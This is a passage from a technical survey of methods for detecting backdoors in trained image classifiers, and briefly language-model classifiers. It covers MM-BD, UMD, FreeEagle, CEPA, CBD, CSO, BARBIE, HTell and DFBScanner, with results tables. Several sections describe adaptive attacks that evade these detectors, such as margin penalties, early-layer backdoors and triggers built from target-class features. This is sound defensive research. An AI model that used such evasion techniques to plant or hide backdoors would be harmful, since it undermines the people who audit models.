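An attacker who controls training can remove the signal that MM-BD relies on. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks with an extra penalty on the target's maximum margin. A strong enough penalty prevented MM-BD from detecting the backdoor, but it also lowered the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images. A more effective version also rewarded large margins for the other classes, so that the target no longer stood out. The resulting network had a p-value of 0.34 and an attack success rate of 96%. Its accuracy on clean images was 88.8%, compared with about 91% for an ordinary attack.

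They argue that the extra training time will discourage attackers, because one pass through the training data took 642 minutes with this objective, while all of ordinary training took 35 minutes. But less than 11 hours on one graphics card is not much for someone who wants a network to pass inspection. The paper's reviewers also raised concerns about weak resistance to such attacks and false alarms on datasets with few classes, and Wang and colleagues accepted their assessment.

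A large margin doesn't prove there is a backdoor, either. When the researchers trained a clean network with a term that rewarded a large margin for "truck", its accuracy was a normal 91.4%, but its p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. No honest developer would add such a term, but uneven data can have a similar effect. They also trained clean networks on 1,000 images of each class except "truck", which had more. MM-BD worked with a moderate excess but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. Many developers resample their data to even out the classes, but a defender who receives only the finished network cannot check whether they did.

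Poisoning also makes the target class larger, so class imbalance could have explained the detections. To rule this out, the researchers trained a backdoored network on 4,000 images per class, including the poisoned ones. MM-BD still detected the backdoor, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

All-to-all attacks defeat this test, as they do the median-based ones, because they inflate the margin of every class. The margins still differ from those of clean networks. In ten all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, a threshold set using ten clean networks separated attacked networks from clean ones almost perfectly, but a defender would rarely have those clean networks.

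### Attacks with many source-target pairs

UMD (unsupervised model detection), the 2023 method of Xiang and colleagues, handles several target classes. It estimates a trigger for every ordered pair of classes, as PT-RED does, then tests whether the trigger for one pair also works on another. If a backdoored network classifies triggered automobiles as trucks and triggered cats as dogs, the trigger estimated for the first pair should also make it classify cats as dogs. In a clean network, there is no reason to expect a change that turns automobiles into trucks to also turn cats into dogs.

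For two class pairs a = (s, t) and a′ = (s′, t′), the transferability T(a → a′) is the share of clean images from s′ that the network assigns to t′ after the trigger estimated for a is added to them. A ten-class network has 90 pairs and therefore 8,010 such values. Xiang and colleagues prove that if the attack always succeeds and the triggers are estimated perfectly, transferability from one attacked pair to another is at least as high as from an attacked pair to an unattacked one.

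UMD uses these values to choose a set A of suspicious pairs, in which no source class appears twice. It looks for the set that maximises

H(A) = (lowest average transfer between a member and the other members) − (highest average transfer from the members to a pair outside)

The first average counts transfer in both directions. The second term keeps the set from being too small. For example, three pairs might be under attack, with transfer of 0.9 among them and 0.1 everywhere else. A set with only two of them has H = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the third pair, which is outside the set, transfers just as well. The full set has H = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Adding an unattacked pair lowers the first term to 0.1, and H falls to 0.

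There are too many possible sets to try them all, so UMD starts with the two pairs that have the highest transfer between them. It repeatedly adds the pair that gives the highest H until the set has as many pairs as there are classes, then keeps the best set found along the way. The search returns a set even for a clean network, so UMD needs a separate test to decide whether the network was attacked.

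That test uses the reciprocals of the estimated trigger sizes. It takes the median and the MAD of the pairs outside A, and measures how far the median of the pairs inside A lies above the median outside:

r = (median inside − median outside) / (1.4826 × MAD outside)

The median and MAD come only from unselected pairs, so the attacked pairs cannot inflate them if the selection was correct. Taking the median inside the selected set also makes one natural backdoor unlikely to raise an alarm by itself. The threshold is the value that the largest of N independent normal scores would exceed 5% of the time, where N is the number of pairs outside the set. It is about 3.2 for ten classes and five selected pairs, and about 4.0 for the 43 traffic signs.

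When Xiang and colleagues skipped selection by transferability and applied a MAD test to the trigger sizes of all pairs, the test flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 networks. The full method flagged one of them.

They then tested 280 attacked networks whose trigger was either a faint X over the whole picture or a small patch. The table shows the share of attacks that each method detected on CIFAR-10. K-Arm is the 2021 method by Shen and colleagues.

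| Attack | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | K-Arm | UMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes to one target | 55% | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 random pairs | 20% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 random pairs | 20% | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 random pairs | 30% | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| All classes, each to a different target | 30% | 45% | 45% | 95% |

Averaged over such attacks, UMD detected 91% on CIFAR-10, 91% on traffic signs and 85% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. K-Arm, the best of the five methods it was compared with, detected 74%, 87% and 77%. The researchers chose K-Arm's threshold by looking at the results, which a real defender could not do. However, they chose it to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, while UMD raised false alarms on 10%, 10% and 20% of the clean networks. The 4-point gain on traffic signs might disappear at equal false-alarm rates, but the gain on all-to-all attacks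 is too large to explain this way.

UMD identifies the source and target class of each pair it selects. When it detected an attack, it found 88% to 100% of the true pairs on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, compared with 72% to 90% on traffic signs and 65% to 96% on Imagenette. The lowest figure was for all-to-all attacks on Imagenette, where natural backdoors probably interfered with the selection. Fine-tuning the attacked CIFAR-10 networks on the detected pairs reduced the average attack success rate to 11.2% or less.

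The method needs at least two attacked pairs to transfer between, yet it detected 80% of the one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10 because collateral damage adds pairs that respond to the same trigger. The detection rate would presumably fall if the attacker suppressed this damage with correctly labelled triggered images.

UMD drops the assumptions about which classes the attack connects, but it still has to estimate triggers, and each estimate assumes a particular form of trigger. In the main experiments, the researchers ran PT-RED's search for faint overlays and Neural Cleanse's search for patches, and raised an alarm if either found an attack. For warped and blended triggers, they switched to PT-RED's search for a common shift in the network's internal activations.

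### Synthetic features instead of images

A model-sharing website may have no images with which to scan uploaded networks. Fu, Zhang and colleagues designed *FREEEAGLE* (2023) for this case. It splits the network at a middle layer and examines only the later part, which turns features into class scores. The earlier layers have already converted a patch, an overlay or a photographic filter into activations, so the detector doesn't have to model the trigger's appearance.

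For each class k, FreeEagle creates an artificial feature vector that the later layers classify as k with high confidence. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them by gradient descent, with a small penalty on their size. It does this twice and averages the results. It then passes each averaged vector through the later layers and records the class probabilities in a K × K table, where the entry in row s and column t is the probability of class t for the vector made for class s.

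These probabilities are tiny, but a backdoor should affect them. For the trigger to change the prediction, the later layers have to weaken the normal evidence for the source classes and favour the target. Ideal automobile features might therefore give "truck" a probability of 0.01, while the other wrong classes get 0.00001.

FreeEagle sets the diagonal of the table to zero and averages each column, which gives one score per possible target. It compares the largest column average with the quartiles Q1 and Q3 of all the averages:

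M = (largest − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1)

If Q1 is 0.001, Q3 is 0.003 and the largest average is 0.011, then M is 4. The column with the largest average identifies the target class. An unusually large entry within that column suggests a possible source class, but Fu and colleagues do not test how often that class is the true source.

Similar classes complicate the score. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, ideal dog features gave "cat" a fairly high probability, and M was 0.96. A backdoor from "dog" to "ship" raised the "ship" column too, but not far above the others. This widened the spread between the quartiles, and M fell to 0.40. A low M can also indicate a backdoor, so the final score is the distance between M and a typical clean value, which the researchers set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

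For each setting, they chose an alarm threshold that flagged at most 5% of the clean networks in a random 30% of the attacked and clean networks, then tested it on the rest. The table shows the share of attacks detected with at most 5% of the clean networks flagged. The source-specific attacks used triggered images with correct labels to limit the trigger's effect on images outside the source classes.

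| Dataset | Classes | Patch, any source | Overlay, any source | Filter, any source | Patch, source-specific | Overlay, source-specific | Filter, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 89% | 76% | 84% |
| ImageNet subset | 20 | 99% | 86% | 99% | 74% | 73% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98% | 73% | 85% | 71% | 72% | 74% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 97% | 81% | 79% | 78% | 70% | 72% |

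Neural Cleanse detected at most 33% of the source-specific attacks in any of these settings, although it used clean images. FreeEagle also detected 62% of the attacks whose trigger was a natural feature of the scene, such as a green meadow behind a sheep.

These rates depend on having attacked and clean networks from the same setting to choose the threshold. When Fu and colleagues used one threshold for all datasets, architectures and attacks, FreeEagle detected 65% of attacked networks, about twice the rate of the next best method, with 4% false alarms. A website checking unfamiliar uploads could expect results closer to these. Detection also weakens when there are few classes, because the quartiles are then computed from few numbers, and when the attacker trains without the usual random alterations of the images.

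An attacker who knows how FreeEagle works can place the backdoor in the early layers by training them to give triggered images the features of genuine target images, then training the later layers on clean data alone. FreeEagle detected only 44% of these attacks on traffic signs when it inspected the same layer that the attacker had used. But the backdoor worked less well when the attacker chose an earlier layer, and at the tenth layer the attack succeeded only about 5% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend inspecting an early layer. The attack remains a problem if someone finds a way to plant a reliable backdoor even earlier.

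### A common shift in feature space

In *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose CEPA, which uses a few clean images to search for a trigger, based on the idea that the trigger's effect is simpler inside the network than in the pixels. They point out that a pattern can be combined with an image in countless ways, so no list of trigger forms can be complete. But later layers mostly add up weighted activations, so different pixel changes may produce nearly the same shift in the features.

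PT-RED's feature version adds one fixed shift directly to the activations. CEPA instead lets every image x have its own pixel change δ_x, and asks that the resulting shifts agree. For a possible target t, it minimises the average over the clean images of

−log p_t(x + δ_x) + λ |f(x + δ_x) − f(x) − μ|²

Here p_t is the probability of class t, f gives the activations of a chosen layer and μ is the average shift. The first term moves images to class t, and the second penalises shifts that differ from μ. The search alternates between adjusting the pixel changes and recalculating μ. Like PT-RED's search, it begins with no change, and it adjusts λ automatically to keep about 90% of the images in class t.

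In a backdoored network, the shifts for the true target should be large and consistent. CEPA therefore computes two scores per class, the size |μ| and the ratio σ/|μ|, where σ is the typical distance of the individual shifts from μ. A large size or a small ratio is suspicious if it is an outlier under the median-and-MAD rule with a threshold of 2. The table gives the outlier scores for five CIFAR-10 networks, four backdoored with different triggers and one clean.

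| Layer and score | Patch | Warp | Chessboard | Blended picture | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, size | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| Layer 5, ratio | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Layer 13, size | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| Layer 13, ratio | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

The size score at layer 5 clearly separated the attacked networks, but a defender does not know in advance which layer to use. Li and colleagues suggest testing several layers and raising an alarm if any score reaches 2. That rule would have flagged their clean network, which scored 2.02 at layer 13. Each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm. If a single test with ten classes has a 21% chance, as calculated earlier for normally distributed scores, four independent tests would have about a 61% chance. Combining layers therefore requires a stricter threshold, and one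 clean network is far too little data to set it.

The recovered shifts describe the real backdoor. The researchers took μ from the search and looked for pixel changes that would produce it in new images. With these changes, the classifier assigned 81% to 93% of the new images to the target class.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the network to make the trigger's shifts inconsistent, and CEPA still found the backdoor with a score of 46. However, the attacker targeted the layer before the logits while CEPA examined layer 5, so an attack on the layer CEPA examines remains untested. The search took about 2 hours on a CIFAR-10 network that had taken 20 minutes to train, and about 40 hours on CIFAR-100. CEPA as tested identifies the target class, and a version that searched each source–target pair separately would also identify the source class but would need K − 1 times as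 many searches.

### A guarantee for noise-resistant triggers

None of these methods guarantees that it will detect any particular set of backdoors. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), short for "certified backdoor detector", gives such a guarantee for one kind of trigger. It relies on the idea that a useful trigger should keep working when the image is slightly noisy. If the trigger is also small, a clean image lies close to its triggered copy, so adding random noise to the clean image will sometimes make the network classify it as the target class.

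CBD takes one correctly classified image from each of the K classes and makes 1,024 noisy copies of each image by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For each image, it records the share of copies assigned to each class. It then averages these shares over the K images, and the largest average is the local dominant probability (LDP). Suppose there are four classes. If every noisy copy keeps its image's original class, each class has an average share of one quarter, so the LDP is 0.25. If copies of the three non-target images are assigned to the target class 60% of the time, and copies of the target's own image always are, the LDP is (3 × 0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.7. The class with the largest average share is the suspected target. The method does not identify the source classes.

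To judge the suspect's LDP, the defender trains N small clean networks on the available clean images and computes the LDP of each, which gives a measured null distribution instead of an assumed one. With 100 such networks, CBD raises an alarm at the 5% level if the suspect's LDP is larger than at least 95 of theirs. The small networks are trained on little data, though, and some have very high LDPs that make the test too cautious, so the defender can ignore the m largest values as outliers.

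The guarantee compares two properties of the trigger. Let Δ be the largest L2 change that it makes to any of the K images, and let π be the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that go to the target. If S is the LDP that a network must exceed to raise an alarm, CBD is certain to detect the attack when

Δ < σ × (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(S))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The reason is that moving the centre of the noise by Δ can lower the target's share only by a limited amount. If the inequality holds, the share around every clean image is still above S, and so is their average. With σ = 1 and S = 0.4, a trigger that survives noise 90% of the time is certain to be found if it is smaller than 1.53. If it survives 60% of the time, the limit falls to 0.51.

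The defender does not know Δ or π, so the certificate cannot show that a network is clean. The absence of an alarm shows only that any backdoor in the network must be too large or too sensitive to noise to satisfy the inequality. The theorem also applies to natural backdoors, so they can also raise alarms.

Avoiding false alarms also requires assuming that the small networks tend to have higher LDPs than a well-trained clean network, which Xiang and colleagues confirmed on four datasets. Under this assumption, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate averages about 6% for 100 small networks with m = 0, but about 25% with m = 20. The outlier adjustment therefore increases sensitivity but weakens the protection against false alarms.

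The first test used random overlays with a norm of at most 0.75, which suit the certificate. With the best settings, the guarantee covered 98% of the attacks on traffic signs, 84% on house numbers, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on TinyImageNet. The detector found 100%, 100%, 98% and 72% of the attacks, in the same order. The next table shows results for common triggers with m = 0, with the certified share in brackets.

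| Dataset | Patch | Chessboard | Blended | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 75% (5%) | 95% (80%) | 80% (20%) | 0% |
| House numbers | 75% (45%) | 100% (100%) | 80% (75%) | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% (5%) | 100% (90%) | 45% (30%) | 0% |

The inequality does not cover most patches because they change a picture too much, though the detector often finds them. On CIFAR-10, setting m to 20 raised the detection rate for patches from 50% to 75%, but CBD then flagged 25% of the clean networks.

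Unlike MM-BD's margins, the LDP was not sensitive to class sizes. Its average was 0.445 for 20 clean networks trained on 3,000 house-number images per class, and 0.429 for another 20 trained with 4,400 extra images in one class.

The guarantee covers attacks with one trigger and one target, and it excludes triggers that noise destroys, such as the slight warp, which CBD could not detect. To counter the warp while the network is in use, Xiang and colleagues propose classifying many noisy copies of each image and taking the majority vote. On traffic signs and house numbers, small amounts of noise sharply reduced the warp's success rate with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

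## 2025–2026: removing ordinary class features from the score

MM-BD, Neural Cleanse and PT-RED all rely on the attacked class, or pair of classes, having the most extreme score. But some clean classes look so unlike the others that they get extreme scores without any attack. Such a class can cause a false alarm in a clean network, or score as highly as the target class in an attacked one, so that the target no longer looks like an outlier. Detection can also fail when the trigger is weak, because an attacker who poisons just enough images for the backdoor to work may raise the target's score too little for a test to detect.

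Yang and colleagues trace both failures to what a class score contains. A clean class's score reflects only the features that make its genuine images recognisable, which they call intrinsic features. The target class's score also reflects the trigger. If the detector's search has to avoid intrinsic features, a clean class's score should be low, while the target class should keep the part of its score that comes from the trigger. They call this method class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) and add it to existing detectors.

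### A linear example

Suppose the logit of class k is w_k · z, and a detector looks for the feature vector z of length 1 that gives the largest logit. The best z always points along w_k, and the logit it reaches is the length of w_k. Suppose there are three features, which respond to trucks, to frogs and to the trigger, and that poisoning has taught the network to treat the trigger as evidence for "truck":

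w_truck = (3, 0, 4)

w_frog = (0, 6, 0)

"Truck" reaches a score of 5 and "frog" reaches 6, so "frog" looks more suspicious even though it was not attacked. The scores change if z must be perpendicular to the genuine images of the class. Genuine trucks lie along the first feature, so the search for "truck" can use only the other two, and its score reaches 4 when z points along the trigger. Genuine frogs lie along the second feature, and "frog" has no weight on the others, so its score falls to 0.

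The same happens with any number of features if each clean class's weight vector is a sum of positive multiples of the feature vectors z_i of its own training images:

w_k = Σ γ_i z_i

The constraint requires z · z_i = 0 for every one of those images, so w_k · z is 0 too. The target's sum also includes poisoned images. Their vectors contain the trigger, which no combination of genuine target images can normally reproduce, so part of w_t remains under the constraint. The length of that part is the target's new score.

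Yang and colleagues say that linear support vector machines and perceptrons satisfy the condition on w_k. However, the usual training rules for more than two classes also subtract vectors that belong to other classes, so the clean scores would shrink but not vanish. A z can satisfy the constraint only if the genuine images leave some directions free. With 5,000 images per class and 512 features, the images would normally span the whole space, so no z would satisfy it.

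### The mask and the penalty

For real networks, the researchers replace the strict constraint with a penalty, which they compute from a few clean images. They take the features z from the last convolutional layer and learn a mask v_k for each class, with one number between 0 and 1 for every feature. The mask minimises, over the clean images of class k,

loss(v_k × z, k) − loss((1 − v_k) × z, k)

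The first loss is small when the rest of the network can recognise the class from the features that the mask keeps, and the second is large when it cannot do so from the other features. The mask therefore selects the features that the network relies on to recognise that class.

When the detector searches for evidence that t is a target, it pays a penalty for any image x whose features resemble those selected features:

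C_t(x) = average over clean images x′ of class t of max(0, cos(z(x), v_t × z(x′)))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Taking the maximum with 0 ignores negative cosines, so a vector that points away from the class has no advantage in the search. Without this step, the detection rate for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 fell from 96% to 70%. Using one mask for all classes lowered it from 96% to 88%.

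MM-BD, which looks for the image with the largest margin, now minimises

−(margin of class t at x) + λC_t(x)

The detector still uses the margin alone as the score, so the penalty only influences which image the search finds. Neural Cleanse and PT-RED apply the penalty to clean images after adding the candidate trigger. Neural Cleanse still scores each class by the size of the mask, and PT-RED still scores each pair of classes by the size of the change. In both methods, a clean class should need a larger trigger than before, because the search can no longer succeed by drawing something that looks like the class, as Neural Cleanse's search had done for CIFAR-10's airplanes. The researchers set λ to 400 for MM-BD, 0.1 for PT-RED and 0.01 for Neural Cleanse to give the penalty about as much influence as the original objective.

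### Results with and without CSO

Yang and colleagues kept the poisoning rates near the minimum, so that each attack succeeded roughly 90% of the time. They tested ordinary attacks and what they call mixed-label attacks, which add correctly labelled triggered images to limit collateral damage. The attacks had one source class on CIFAR-10 and seven on both the German traffic signs and 40 classes of TinyImageNet. The next table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over four triggers: a small patch, a faint chessboard, a single pixel and a blended patch.

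| Networks | Neural Cleanse | with CSO | PT-RED | with CSO | MM-BD | with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary attacks | 76 | 86 | 75 | 78 | 55 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed-label attacks | 37 | 58 | 66 | 75 | 18 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 72 | 70 | 62 | 72 | 86 | 96 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attacks | 59 | 78 | 37 | 55 | 53 | 92 |
| Traffic signs, mixed-label attacks | 41 | 52 | 27 | 43 | 39 | 66 |
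| Traffic signs, clean | 62 | 74 | 42 | 66 | 76 | 86 |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary attacks | 73 | 85 | 65 | 76 | 56 | 89 |
| TinyImageNet, mixed-label attacks | 55 | 64 | 48 | 62 | 34 | 61 |
| TinyImageNet, clean | 10 | 28 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 88 |

CSO raised the average detection rate in every row, and MM-BD gained the most. CSO also reduced MM-BD's false alarms on all three datasets, so the gain did not come from a looser threshold. Even with CSO, Neural Cleanse flagged 72% of the clean networks on TinyImageNet, so its high detection rate there is little evidence that it can distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones.

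The researchers trained ten networks for each attack and ran each detector five times per network with different random starts. A gap of 10 points in a single test can therefore come from one network. The averages over four triggers are more reliable, and the largest differences in single tests are too big to be chance. For example, for the faint chessboard on CIFAR-10 with mixed labels, MM-BD detected none of the attacks without CSO and 66% with it.

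Even with CSO, MM-BD detected only 20% of the one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10 that slightly warped the picture, 48% of those that computed a separate trigger for each image and 36% of those that reduced the number of colours. The low poisoning rates explain much of this. In attacks that used every other class as a source, raising the rate to 10% brought detection to 96% for the warp and per-image triggers and 88% for colour reduction. The penalty may also remove part of the signal for triggers whose features resemble the target's intrinsic features. In the last convolutional layer, the features of images with reduced colours had a similarity of 0.63 to those intrinsic features, compared with 0.73 among genuine target images. For the small patch, the figures were 0.32 and 0.56.

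An attacker can make the backdoor harder to find by adding more triggered images with correct labels. With mislabelled images fixed at 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, MM-BD with CSO detected 96% of the patch attacks when no triggered images were correctly labelled, 70% when there were as many correctly labelled as mislabelled, and 46% when there were three times as many. The attack success rate fell only from 92% to 89%.

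The extra images are a small burden for the attacker, so CSO has not solved the problem of source-specific attacks. It also has limited success with other types of network. On mixed-label patch attacks, CSO raised MM-BD's detection rate from 0% to 36% in VGG-16 networks and from 0% to 20% in vision transformers.

### Attacks designed to defeat CSO

CSO assumes that the trigger differs from the target class's intrinsic features, so the obvious way to evade it is to build the trigger from those features. Yang and colleagues chose "dog" as the target class and a 16 × 16 picture of a dog's face as the trigger pattern. They blended a random 8 × 8 piece of the face into each source-class image they poisoned, so that the poisoned images together contained the whole face.

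The blend ratio, or strength of the pasted piece, ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.8, the triggered images had a similarity of 0.64 to the intrinsic features of dogs, almost as high as the 0.67 among genuine dogs. MM-BD with CSO still detected 90% of these attacks, and it detected at least 96% at lower ratios. If triggered images activated only dog features, the penalty should have hidden the backdoor, so the network must have retained something else about the trigger, which the paper does not identify. At high ratios, the dog's face is also plainly visible in the poisoned pictures, so a person can notice the attack more easily.

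With CSO, the detection rate was also high, at 98%, against Qi and colleagues' adaptive blended attack. CSO did less well against attackers who control training. Yang and colleagues used Tan and Shokri's method, which trains the network to give triggered and clean images similar features. MM-BD alone detected none of these backdoors, and adding CSO raised detection to 40%. For a similar attack on a pretrained image encoder, CSO raised detection from 4% to 60%.

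### The clean images CSO needs

MM-BD originally needed no images, but with CSO it needs some clean images. Most tests used 10 images per class, but those of PT-RED on CIFAR-10 used 100. MM-BD did nearly as well with five, but with only one it wrongly flagged 30% of the clean networks as backdoored. Mislabelling 30% of the images lowered detection of ordinary patch attacks only from 96% to 90%, and blurring the images or changing their colours made almost no difference.

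*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) extended the method to language models used as classifiers, where the penalty keeps the search from choosing words that simply express the target answer.

### BARBIE: which features win when two classes mix

CSO still works only if one class stands out from the others in the same network. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the suspect network with clean networks. Earlier methods measured latent separability as the distance between the features of poisoned and clean images, and attackers learned to shrink that distance. BARBIE measures separability by how strongly one class's features control the prediction when the detector mixes them with another class's.

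Let v_b be a feature vector from a middle layer that the later layers classify as b, and v_k one that they classify as k. The relative competition score is the smallest share β of v_k in the mixture that changes the prediction to k:

RCS(b→k) = smallest β for which (1 − β)v_b + βv_k is classified as k

Suppose there are only two classes and the later layers are linear. If the logit of "truck" minus the logit of "automobile" is −8 at the automobile vector and +2 at the truck vector, the difference at the mixture is −8(1 − β) + 2β, which reaches 0 at β = 0.8. The automobile features dominate, since the mixture must be 80% truck before the difference reaches 0. Starting from the truck vector, mixing in 20% automobile is enough to bring the difference down to 0.

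The researchers first computed the scores from real CIFAR-10 images, using triggered images for the attacked network's target class. When the trigger worked on every class, the target's average score against the other classes was 0.65, compared with 0.52 and 0.44 for the two classes they examined in a clean network. The averages were lower under other attacks, at 0.32 for the source class of a source-specific attack, 0.17 for the target class with per-image triggers, and 0.35 for the target class with the adaptive patch of Qi and colleagues.

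Zhang and colleagues argue that the score is hard to evade because every backdoor must change the output with a small alteration to the image, so triggered features must dominate ordinary ones. This argument explains high scores but not low ones, which they attribute to triggered features that work only in combination with particular images. It therefore leaves open whether an attacker could keep scores in the normal range, so the case for BARBIE has to rest on its test results.

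### Computing the scores without images

The defender has no images, so BARBIE constructs two feature vectors for each class by gradient descent. The ordinary vector v_k minimises the classification loss for class k. In an attacked network, the ordinary vector for the target can mix genuine features with the trigger's. The isolated vector also pushes down the other m − 1 classes, by minimising

loss(v, k) − (α/(m − 1)) × Σ loss(v, k′)

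where the sum runs over the other classes k′, and α is usually 0.5. This should favour the trigger's features, much as MM-BD's margin does. BARBIE then computes the score for every pair, mixing the isolated vector of one class with the ordinary vector of the other. The second vector matters most on small problems. When the researchers used only ordinary vectors, the average detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 97% to 41%.

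BARBIE calculates indicators from the table of scores, 127 for ten classes. They include every individual score, the averages for each class in both directions, the differences between those averages, and statistics such as the standard deviation and skewness of the whole table. For each indicator, the method records the range found in a set of clean networks and widens it, more so for indicators that vary more. It flags a suspect network that falls outside these ranges.

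Like an order-statistic p-value, the widening allows for the chance that at least one of many values will look extreme even in a clean network. The main experiments set the ranges from 60 clean networks per dataset. Another clean network would fall outside a single indicator's range about 3% of the time (2 in 61), and if the 127 indicators were independent, it would almost always fall outside at least one range. The indicators overlap heavily, so the real rate was lower, but BARBIE still flagged 16% to 22% of clean networks without the widening, compared with 0.3% to 3.7% with it.

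### BARBIE's results and a conflicting test

Zhang and colleagues trained 200 attacked networks for each attack on each of four datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, Imagenette and traffic signs. BARBIE detected at least 91% of the attacks for every trigger that worked on all source classes, and at least 84% for every source-specific trigger. FreeEagle detected an average of 57% to 76% of the source-specific attacks, depending on the dataset. Against the adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues, BARBIE detected at least 99.6% on each dataset. It also detected every all-to-all attack in this group, because it does not need one class to stand out. However, it does not identify the target class.

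The researchers then designed two attacks. One trained the network to give triggered images the features of genuine target-class images, and the other spread triggered images widely in feature space so that no single vector could represent them. BARBIE detected each attack more than 99% of the time. Neither attack trained the network to keep the competition scores within the normal range, so the most direct attack on BARBIE remains untested.

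BARBIE needs clean networks with the same task and design as the network being checked. An ordinary defender rarely has these, although a model-sharing site that checks many uploads might keep a collection. When the researchers used clean networks trained on a different dataset and relaxed the settings, the average detection rate was 79% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on Imagenette, with about 6% false alarms. For source-specific triggers on CIFAR-10, the detection rate was only 43% to 60%, except for one trigger that combines the features of several classes.

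BARBIE did much worse in a later test. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, ran it on 1,350 attacked and 232 clean networks. It flagged 87.9% of the attacked networks but also 59% of the clean ones. They suggest that clean networks trained from different random starts vary too much to fit BARBIE's ranges.

The number of clean networks probably matters too. Yu and colleagues calibrated on about 150 clean networks across 20 combinations of dataset and network design, which is seven or eight for each combination. With so few, a new clean network would fall outside a given indicator's range about a quarter of the time, before any widening of that range. Zhang and colleagues also found that false alarms fell sharply as they added clean networks. The two results are therefore compatible, but a defender with fewer than ten matching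 clean networks should expect results closer to the second.

### Why the target class should stand out in the last layer

BARBIE took about 100 minutes per network in that test, mostly because it runs a search for every class and examines every pair. Two detectors from May 2026 avoid any search by examining only the network's head, the last layer or layers, which turn features into logits.

Let h be the features of an ordinary image from a class other than the target t, and let the trigger change them to h + δ. For the attack to succeed with a margin of Δ, the head must satisfy, for every other class j,

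(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ

The first term is negative when j is the image's true class. If it is −5 and Δ is 2, the other two terms must add up to at least 7. This can happen if the target's weight vector is longer or points more towards δ, or if the constant b_t is larger.

Ordinary training moves the head in this direction. Each triggered image with features z and the target label changes w_t in proportion to (1 − p_t)z and b_t in proportion to 1 − p_t, where p_t is the probability that the network currently gives to the target. These updates are large early in training, when p_t is small. Genuine target images cause the same kind of update, but the head now has to assign two different groups of images to the target, so the target's region of feature space should grow.

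However, the inequality can also hold without a change to the head if the earlier layers make δ larger or turn it towards w_t. An attacker can use this to evade both detectors.

### HTell: random vectors as probes

HTell, a detector by Yu, Yin and colleagues, sends random vectors directly into the head and records the probability it gives to each class. If the target's region has grown, more of the random vectors should land in it. The class with the highest average probability is the suspected target, and HTell flags the model as backdoored if that average exceeds a threshold. For PreActResNet-18 networks, HTell replaces the average with the square root of the summed squared probabilities, because only some of the vectors produce a strong response.

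In one experiment with classifiers built on pretrained encoders, the threshold was 0.179 for ten classes and 0.081 for 43 classes. If the probabilities were spread evenly, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.023.

The random vectors must match the features that the head normally receives. To find the range of these features, HTell passes 32 images of random noise through the earlier layers. It draws values between 0 and 1 for networks whose features cannot be negative, and normally distributed values for most others. On PreActResNet-18 networks, HTell detected 98% of attacks with normally distributed vectors and 57% with values between 0 and 1. On ResNet-18, values between 0 and 1 worked better.

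The main test covered 4,850 attacked and 426 clean networks from four datasets. HTell detected 99.03% of the attacks and flagged nine clean networks (2.11%). It averaged 12.7 milliseconds per network on a graphics card and 83 on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. On the smaller benchmark described above, MM-BD detected 35% of attacks with 19% false alarms, even though the researchers had retuned its threshold for each combination of dataset and network.

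These attacks were stronger than those of Yang and colleagues, because the default poisoning rate was 10%. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with eight different patches and a poisoning rate of 1%, HTell detected 43 of 48 attacks. The experiments did not test rates as low as 0.1%, at which a patch can still work.

All-to-all and clean-label attacks do not always produce one dominant class. For these attacks, the researchers compare the whole profile of class probabilities with the average profile of clean networks. This comparison detected 693 of 700 all-to-all attacks and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean networks, but it does not identify the target classes.

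### DFBScanner: outliers among the weights

DFBScanner, introduced by Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examines the weights and constants of the last layer without running the network. It calculates 12 quantities for each class, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the constant b_k and the average angle between that class's weight vector and the others. It also converts each quantity into four measures of how far the class lies from the rest, including a z-score and the distance beyond quartile-based limits. Two combined measures bring the total to 62 indicators.

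Several indicators are necessary because different attacks affect the network differently. In one CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger, the target class's average weight looked normal, but its constant was the largest of the ten classes. In the same tests, an earlier detector that checked only the average weight found 64% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean networks.

DFBScanner gives each class an outlier score by averaging a set of indicators selected for the dataset and network design. It flags a network as backdoored when its list of scores differs too much from the average list for clean networks, as measured by the cosine between them. The class with the highest score is then the suspected target.

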